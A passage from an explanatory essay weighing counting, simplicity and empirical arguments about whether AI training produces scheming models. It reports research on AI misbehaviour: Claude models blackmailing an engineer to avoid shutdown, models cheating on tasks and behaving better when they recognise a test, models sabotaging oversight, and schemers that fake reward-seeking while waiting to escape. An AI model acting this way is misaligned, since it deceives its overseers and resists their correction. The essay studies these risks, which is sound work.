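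Belrose and Pope also give direct reasons to think training disfavours schemers. Deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which are poorly suited to long chains of reasoning. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs do, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it notices a subtle sign that it can escape. The point about depth is weaker for models that reason in writing, because they can spread a long argument over many steps, though people can then read that reasoning.

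They conclude that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, puts it under 1% for AI powerful enough to transform society.

### Counting functions or counting programs

Turner's 2024 memo quotes a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay at length and says that the counting argument provides about zero evidence of scheming. The memo also objects, more narrowly, that people have wrongly counted functions instead of parameter settings, which leaves room for a better count.

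Hubinger agreed that counting functions doesn't work, but said the arguments in the talk had always concerned parameters. Hubinger used computer programs to show where the parallel with memorisation goes wrong. Suppose some data points lie on a straight line. A huge number of programs produce that line, since we can add any comments we like to the shortest one, even though there seems to be only one way to learn the line and many ways to memorise the points.

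For example, suppose every program is 100 bits long and all programs are equally likely. Describing the line takes 20 bits, and the computer ignores the other 80. Memorising the points takes 60 bits, and the other 40 determine what the program does everywhere else.

| | Line | Memorised points |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | 1 | up to 2<sup>40</sup> |
| Programs | 2<sup>80</sup> | 2<sup>40</sup> |

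A count of functions favours memorisation by up to a trillion to one, but a count of programs favours the line by about the same factor, and so correctly predicts generalisation.

One of the essay's authors replied that nobody had shown that such reasoning about programs applies to neural networks, and that giving shorter programs more weight is a substantial assumption. Hubinger answered that the weights follow from treating each bit as equally likely to be 0 or 1. He added that the example was meant to expose an error in the parallel, and that the case for deception in real networks rests on many assumptions that could be wrong.

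The example also shows why schemers might do better than memorisers. A memoriser needs 60 bits for its table because it has no other way to get the right answers, whereas a schemer can work out what its developers want and do that. Suppose any capable agent uses 50 of its 100 bits for knowledge and planning. A non-schemer needs another 20 bits to specify the intended goal, which leaves 30 free. A schemer needs *d* bits for scheming, but its goal can be anything, so 50 − *d* bits are free. If *d* is 5, schemers outnumber non-schemers by 2<sup>15</sup> (about 33,000) to one, but if *d* is 25, non-schemers outnumber schemers by 32 to one.

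In a comment on the essay, Steven Byrnes described counting and simplicity as two forms of the same argument. The list of possible goals is much longer than a list containing only helpfulness, and the string "The goal is" is shorter than "The goal is helpfulness". If a program stops after "The goal is", whatever bits come next determine the goal. An instruction to choose a goal at random is therefore simple, even though most of the goals it produces are complicated.

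### What to expect before the evidence

Carlsmith replied to Belrose and Pope without relying on a count of programs. He thinks someone who knew nothing about how training selects networks should have given substantial weight to the possibility that networks would memorise, and that its turning out false doesn't show that person reasoned badly.

Carlsmith returned to Bob, whose city also has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. By the hazy argument, Bob probably spent last Saturday afternoon at the cinema, but he played golf because he likes it better. Carlsmith doesn't think this mistake should make us confident that Bob avoided the Chinese restaurants, since giving weight to several possibilities often means giving weight to some that turn out false.

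The golf does rule out the theory that Bob picks venues at random from a list. Similarly, the success of neural networks refutes the theory that training picks at random among the functions that fit the training data. The strict argument depends on something like that theory if it counts functions, but the hazy argument does not.

Carlsmith argues that the success of neural networks counts against scheming only if we can identify a property that training favours and that schemers lack. Schemers share the obvious candidate, consistent behaviour on old and new data, in that they pursue the same long-term goal in training and afterwards. Another candidate is simplicity, but a preference for simplicity may favour schemers. Belrose and Pope also parodied the argument that it does. A memorising network could do something very simple on new data, such as always giving the same answer, so by the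 same reasoning a preference for simplicity should produce memorisers. Carlsmith found this unconvincing, because a function that fits the training data and then switches to a constant answer isn't simple.

He also asked what should replace indifference. If one of 1,000 people in a town is a murderer and we know nothing else, it seems natural to give each a probability of about one in 1,000. One of the essay's authors replied that a detective should use whatever is known about the people. With no information, dividing the probability equally makes sense because we care about not convicting any innocent person. That makes people the right units to count, whereas goals have no such natural units.

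After this exchange, the hazy argument is still evidence, though weak. *Counting arguments in AI safety* takes this position, and its author adds in the comments that a count should change our beliefs less the further it is from how developers actually train systems. A commenter there compares the count to a growing mole with blurred edges, which a doctor should test and which is more worrying than an ordinary mole until then.

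### Weighting the goals

Few defenders of the argument now give every goal equal weight. A reviewer of Belrose and Pope's essay therefore asked what the counting still adds to the argument. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, we can be confident that its chance of heads is close to 0.6, even though almost all possible values for that chance are wrong.

A defender of the counting argument answered that you multiply the number of goals by their relative probability. The defender said the result still favoured models that generalise in ways we don't want, on every reasonable measure they had tried. The reviewer asked why the same argument doesn't rule out image classifiers and helpful assistants, which also depend on networks generalising the way people want.

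A small calculation shows what they disagree about. Suppose there is one intended goal with weight 2<sup>−*a*</sup>, and *N* other goals with weight 2<sup>−*b*</sup> each, all of which would lead to scheming. The odds in favour of scheming are then

*N* × 2<sup>*a*−*b*</sup>.

Let there be a million other goals, each with weight 2<sup>−40</sup>. Together they have a weight of about 9 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, or roughly 2<sup>−20</sup>.

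| Weight of the intended goal | Result | Probability of scheming |
|---|---|---|
| 2<sup>−10</sup> | intended goal ahead by about 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 2<sup>−20</sup> | about even | 49% |
| 2<sup>−30</sup> | schemers ahead by about 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

Every row has a million schemers' goals, each with less weight than the intended goal. The probability of scheming rises from near 0 to near 1 as the description of the intended goal grows from 10 bits to 30. The number of schemers' goals contributes a fixed 20 bits in favor of scheming, so scheming is the more likely outcome only when the intended goal's advantage in weight over each of them is less than 20 bits.

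We can also express the published estimates in bits, although nobody derived them this way. Belrose and Pope's 0.1% corresponds to a lead of about 10 bits for non-schemers, Wheaton's 1% to 6.6 bits, and Carlsmith's 25% to 1.6 bits. The highest and lowest of these estimates differ by about 8 bits, which is small compared with the uncertainty about any of the weights.

The calculation leaves out models that seek reward within the episode and models that pursue a slightly wrong short-term goal. Neither kind is a schemer, so their weight belongs with that of the intended goal. Some of them could still be dangerous, so a low probability of scheming doesn't imply a high probability of safety.

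### How costly is it to specify a goal?

Carlsmith doubts that a simpler goal is much of an advantage, because it takes few bits to pick out a concept that a model already has. Even with 2<sup>50</sup> concepts to choose from, 50 bits are enough. At one parameter per bit, the intended goal would need at most about 50 more parameters than a simpler one, or one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion parameters.

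In a weighted count, however, 50 bits is a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>. Both calculations can be right, because they describe different ways simplicity could matter. If it matters only because spare parameters can help a model score better, 50 parameters make no noticeable difference. If training resembles a random draw of parameters, every extra bit that must take a particular value halves the probability. The volume tests on small networks somewhat support the second possibility, but they didn't measure goals.

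The weights also depend on which concepts are easiest to pick out. If the simplest long-term goal were to maximise hydrogen, a strong preference for simplicity would predict a model with that goal even if all its training concerned gold coins. Carlsmith doubts this, and in most accounts of scheming a model's goal has something to do with its training. But if goals that come up often in training are easier to adopt, the intended goal and reward itself should also get more weight, because they come up most often. In the example above, this might move the intended goal from 2<sup>−30</sup> to 2<sup>−10</sup>.

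### Does scheming slow a model down?

A schemer has to work out that it should seek reward, and keep checking whether it has a real chance to escape. If it also sabotages its developers' work, it has to hide that. A model that wants reward for its own sake doesn't have to do any of this.

Carlsmith compares the extra computation a schemer needs with the parameters it saves by having a simpler goal. If a model performs 10,000 steps in sequence for each input and needs ten of them to decide to seek reward, that decision takes up 0.1% of its computation. To estimate the parameters saved, he supposes that 1% of a trillion parameters store 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, which gives a million parameters per concept. Even a schemer that didn't have to represent honesty at all would then save only 0.0001% of its parameters. The first percentage is a thousand times the second, though equal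 percentages of computation and parameters need not have the same effect on the score.

A model could avoid much of the extra computation by doing this reasoning alongside its other work, or by remembering the conclusion. Carlsmith thinks both the extra computation and the saving could be too small to matter in real training. Developers might make the reasoning a greater disadvantage by putting models under time pressure and offering them fake chances to escape, which would make real ones harder to recognise.

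Carlsmith also suggests that a model might perform better if it valued a task for its own sake. He imagines two people who stack bricks in a desert for a million years, one because he loves it and the other because he will be paid at the end and wants to buy paperclips. He expects the first to be better at it, but gives the comparison little weight because AI systems may not have the competing desires that distract people.

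### Would the model have a reason to scheme?

The counting argument for scheming assumes that the model can plan far enough ahead to scheme. The reviewer of Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that a CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level was easily retrained to seek the coin. Researchers only had to move the coin in a few percent of the training episodes, although countless stranger rules would also have fitted. Byrnes replied that those agents were not capable of scheming. For a capable planner, almost any long-term goal fits the training data, because the best way to achieve it is to give the right answers during training.

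Byrnes accepts that a count of all possible networks is evidence that a network won't be able to deceive anyone. But if we ask about a powerful AI, we have already assumed that training has produced long-term planning, so it no longer matters that few networks can plan that way. The extra computation a schemer needs could still make schemers less likely, though Byrnes thinks this effect might be tiny.

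Besides being able to plan, the model must have a goal that extends beyond the current episode and value it enough to give up other things for it. It must also expect that seeking reward will preserve this goal and that it will later have a chance to act. Carlsmith reports Katja Grace's objection that seeking reward may not preserve the goal. Once a model schemes, it behaves the same whether its goal is to make paperclips or staples, so training does nothing to hold that goal in place, and small changes could turn it into another. The count is large because so many goals lead to the same behaviour, but this may also leave a schemer unable to protect the goal it has. It would still have a reason to scheme if it expected to value whatever goal its successor had, or if different AIs cooperated.

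It also matters whether a model acquires its goals before or after situational awareness. Until it understands that it is in training, it has no reason to hide a long-term goal, and training will penalise that goal whenever it lowers reward. Developers could use this period to test for such goals and train them away. Carlsmith warns that developers may not think of every case to test, and that a model trained on a lot of text may already be close to situational awareness when testing starts.

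We can add these considerations to the formula. If only a fraction *f* of the *N* goals would make scheming worthwhile, and the extra reasoning reduces a schemer's weight by a factor of 2<sup>*c*</sup>, the odds in favour of scheming become

*fN* × 2<sup>*a*−*b*−*c*</sup>.

In the bottom row of the table, schemers lead by about 1,000 to 1. If one goal in 100 makes scheming worthwhile and the extra reasoning takes 4 bits, the odds fall by a factor of 1,600 and the probability of scheming drops from 99.9% to 38%. If the reasoning takes 10 bits, the probability is about 1%.

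## What trained models show about where training lands

The weights in these formulas are unknown, but experiments can reveal what training produces when its data leave several goals open.

If training picks almost arbitrarily among the goals that fit the training data, separate runs should end with unrelated goals, and a model's behaviour in new situations should have little to do with that data. If training instead ends close to what the data suggest, models will still go wrong in new situations, but they will do so by following some feature that accompanied the right answer in training. Models from similar runs will tend to make similar mistakes, and training on new examples that separate the feature from the right answer should correct those mistakes.

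### Coins and colours

The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin are an early example. Langosco, Koch and colleagues reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, so the agents had kept their skills but not the intended goal. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the agent got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels, but a program that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.5%. Most of the agent's successes were therefore probably accidental.

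The agents followed a rule that the training levels plainly suggested, and a little data corrected it. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents missed it far less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for agents to find them anywhere.

Other habits were harder to correct. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. The agents kept using the corner as a guide even when the cheese appeared at various places near it, until those places covered quite a large area.

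In another maze, agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze to investigate this preference. The agents had learned to detect their target through one arbitrary colour channel of the image. Changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, could change an agent's preference.

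This supports the first view, but only for a handful of options. Two runs would agree a third of the time if training were equally likely to reach any of three colour channels, but only once in a million times if it were equally likely to reach any of a million rules. Counting the channels might therefore give a reasonable forecast, but counting all the rules that fit would not.

### From bad code to bad advice

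Game agents start with no knowledge of the world, while language models have already learned from a huge amount of human writing. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* the language model GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for computer code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called *emergent misalignment*.

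In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced this at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on wrong answers caused broad misalignment in every subject, and training on correct ones did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained only on bad advice about cars suggested, among other things, robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

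The model learned much more than the bad car advice in its examples, but it did not acquire a random goal. Wang and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many features. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The most important, called the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

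Training on different subjects therefore produced much the same general misbehaviour, even in reinforcement learning, where the model received only a score for each answer instead of examples to copy. Wang and colleagues infer that general misbehaviour is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. In a weighted count, such a concept takes few bits to specify, no matter how many other goals fit the data.

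A model could also have learned to give bad advice only in the subject it trained on. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues had found this narrow solution much harder to reach than the general one, which was more efficient and more stable. To look for a better solution, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice, using 29 different schedules for changing the size of the training steps during a run. No schedule clearly improved the model's general behaviour while fitting the training data equally well. They could not tell whether the runs had all reached the same solution or different solutions with the same problem.

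The size of the effect depends on details that should not matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. When the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, about 40 safe examples seemed to cure the misalignment and protect the model against further bad advice. When the answers were of similar length, the rapid cure largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that measured rates of misalignment can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects.

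### What earlier training supplies

If fine-tuning draws on concepts a model already has, the model's earlier training should affect the result. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tests this with artificial tasks, each of which has an aligned and a misaligned version. Models were trained first on a mixture of both versions, then on the aligned version, and finally, for a short time, on the misaligned version of one task in one domain. For a hard task, the misbehaviour was about 20% as strong in other domains as in the trained one when the original mixture contained the fewest misaligned examples, and about 37% as strong when it contained the most. For an easy task, the mixture made little difference.

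In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues did something similar with language models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained four from scratch on about 550 billion *tokens* (words or parts of words), varying only what the text said about AI. They asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios, such as whether to make a successor loyal to the model's developers or to the model itself. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The extra documents they wrote about AI covered scenarios like those in the first set of questions, but not those in the second.

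| Text about AI in the training data | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% extra, on misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% extra, on well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Training on documents about well-behaved AIs reduced the odds of a misaligned choice in the first set by a factor of eight, or about three bits. The effect persisted after the researchers trained all four models further to be helpful and safe. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on documents about misaligned AIs now made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one, so models do not simply imitate the documents they are trained on. Choosing the right answer to a written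 question is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models different documents about their intended values, then fine-tuned them identically. The models could still end up with different values. The fine-tuning was therefore compatible with more than one set of values, as counting arguments assume, but the earlier documents determined which set a model acquired.

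### Which corrections carry over

Developers also need to know whether a correction in one situation will hold in others. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to correct this in Claude Sonnet 4.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misaligned actions |
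|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Claude behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of these reasoned examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Claude advises users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice to users was the least like the test, but it worked as well as 28 times as much text about similar dilemmas and gave the best overall result on a broader automated assessment. Training on dilemmas like the test's made the model do well on the test but did not reduce its misbehaviour on separate audits. The quality of the advice also mattered, since the rate of misaligned actions rose to 19% when Claude did not revise its draft answers to fit Anthropic's written account of how it should behave.

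Kutasov and colleagues think the misbehaviour came from a gap in training. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, so when it had to act on its own, it fell back on its original training text's picture of how an AI behaves. They found that Claude misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had another name. In one experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about admirable AIs, none of them about blackmail, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

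These results suggest that training can shape behaviour well beyond the examples used, but that developers can easily mistake a narrow correction for a broad one. Kutasov and colleagues tested mostly small and mid-sized models, and acknowledge that their audits cannot rule out catastrophic actions in untested situations.

### When a simpler solution wins

Training could also favour a misaligned solution because it is simpler, even if the data favour the aligned one. This argument, from *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), is based on *singular learning theory*, a mathematical theory of learning in models such as neural networks.

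They compare two regions of parameter space. One contains a complex, aligned solution, and the other a simple, misaligned one with slightly higher loss. After *n* training examples, *Bayesian inference* gives each region a weight that depends on how many of its parameters fit the data and how well. When *n* is large, a region's weight *Z* satisfies

−ln *Z* ≈ *nL* + λ ln *n*,

where *L* is the lowest loss in the region and λ is its *local learning coefficient*. This coefficient measures complexity and is lower for solutions in broad valleys. If the aligned solution has a loss lower by Δ*L* and a coefficient higher by Δλ, the misaligned region has more weight as long as

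*n*/ln *n* < Δλ/Δ*L*.

For example, if Δ*L* is 0.01, the misaligned solution leads until about 9,100 examples when Δλ is 10, and until about 117,000 when Δλ is 100. Enough data favours the aligned solution, but training may stop before reaching that amount.

If both solutions fit the data equally well, Δ*L* is zero, and the odds in favour of the simpler solution over the aligned one keep growing, roughly as *n*<sup>Δλ</sup>, as more data of the same kind is added. Only examples that the two solutions handle differently can reverse this.

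The argument depends on volume and fit, so it avoids the mistake of giving every goal equal weight. But it assumes that the misaligned solution is simpler. If the aligned one were simpler, the same formula would favour it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small networks, as the theory suggests, first approached a simple solution, which generalised, and later moved to a more complex one, which had memorised its data. They also note that gradient descent does not necessarily find the parameters that are most probable under Bayesian inference.

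### What good behaviour in tests can show

Neither the strict nor the hazy argument predicts that a schemer will misbehave in an experiment. A schemer that recognises a test has a reason to behave well.

Suppose we think there is a 25% chance that a model is a schemer, and it passes a test that a schemer would pass 95% of the time and any other model 99% of the time. The chance that it is a schemer falls only to 24%. If a schemer recognised half of the tests and always failed the others, while other models always passed, passing ten independent tests would reduce the chance to 0.03%. But a model that recognises one test will probably recognise similar ones, so the ten results would not be independent.

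Models are getting better at recognising tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered an obvious way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, the same sentence reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. These results, which peralice calls very tentative, suggest that tests can make a model look more honest than it is elsewhere. They do not imply that the model has a hidden long-term goal.

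The language model GLM-5.3 has shown, without prompting, another ability that scheming requires. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) is a study of the model's written reasoning for the safety organisation Apollo Research. The model occasionally considered that a bad action might be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later, even in tasks that did not mention training. In the study's examples, it seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted, but the same reasoning could help a model preserve bad goals. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this reasoning developed from attempts to work out what would earn reward during reinforcement learning.

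Such examples show that a model can reason this way, but not that the reasoning controls what it does. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) warn against reading too much into them, comparing research on scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. Researchers were excited when a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", but they didn't check how often apt combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later analysed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

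Summerfield and colleagues find similar problems in studies of scheming, including a reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions and unclear theories. Many experiments give a model two conflicting goals in a menacing story and treat its choice of the wrong one as scheming. A model told to recommend one dessert might waver in the same way if it learned that another was better, but this wouldn't alarm anyone. Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments because they take the risk seriously, and they do not claim that scheming is impossible or unlikely.

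The studies by Tice et al. and Kutasov et al. partly answer this criticism, because they compare models with controls and report rates. But both rely on invented dilemmas, and Kutasov et al. suspect that Claude treated theirs as the opening of a dramatic story. Højmark and Newman recommend searching a model's reasoning throughout training instead of testing only the finished model. This would help if the model writes down its reasons, but a scheming model might learn not to.

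### Arguments based on what training rewards

Some arguments that AI could be dangerous do not depend on counting goals. Summerfield and colleagues accept one of them despite their criticisms. Reinforcement learning often produces unwanted behaviour when the reward does not fully capture what people want, and a highly capable system with a vague objective might pursue it by deceiving people or gathering power. On this view, training can push models toward dangerous behaviour even if harmful goals are rare among possible goals.

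Evidence about this argument has to come from what graders reward and how models respond. When Wang and colleagues trained models that cheated on real coding tasks, the models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. That supports part of the concern, though deceiving people more often in experiments falls far short of being able to take over.
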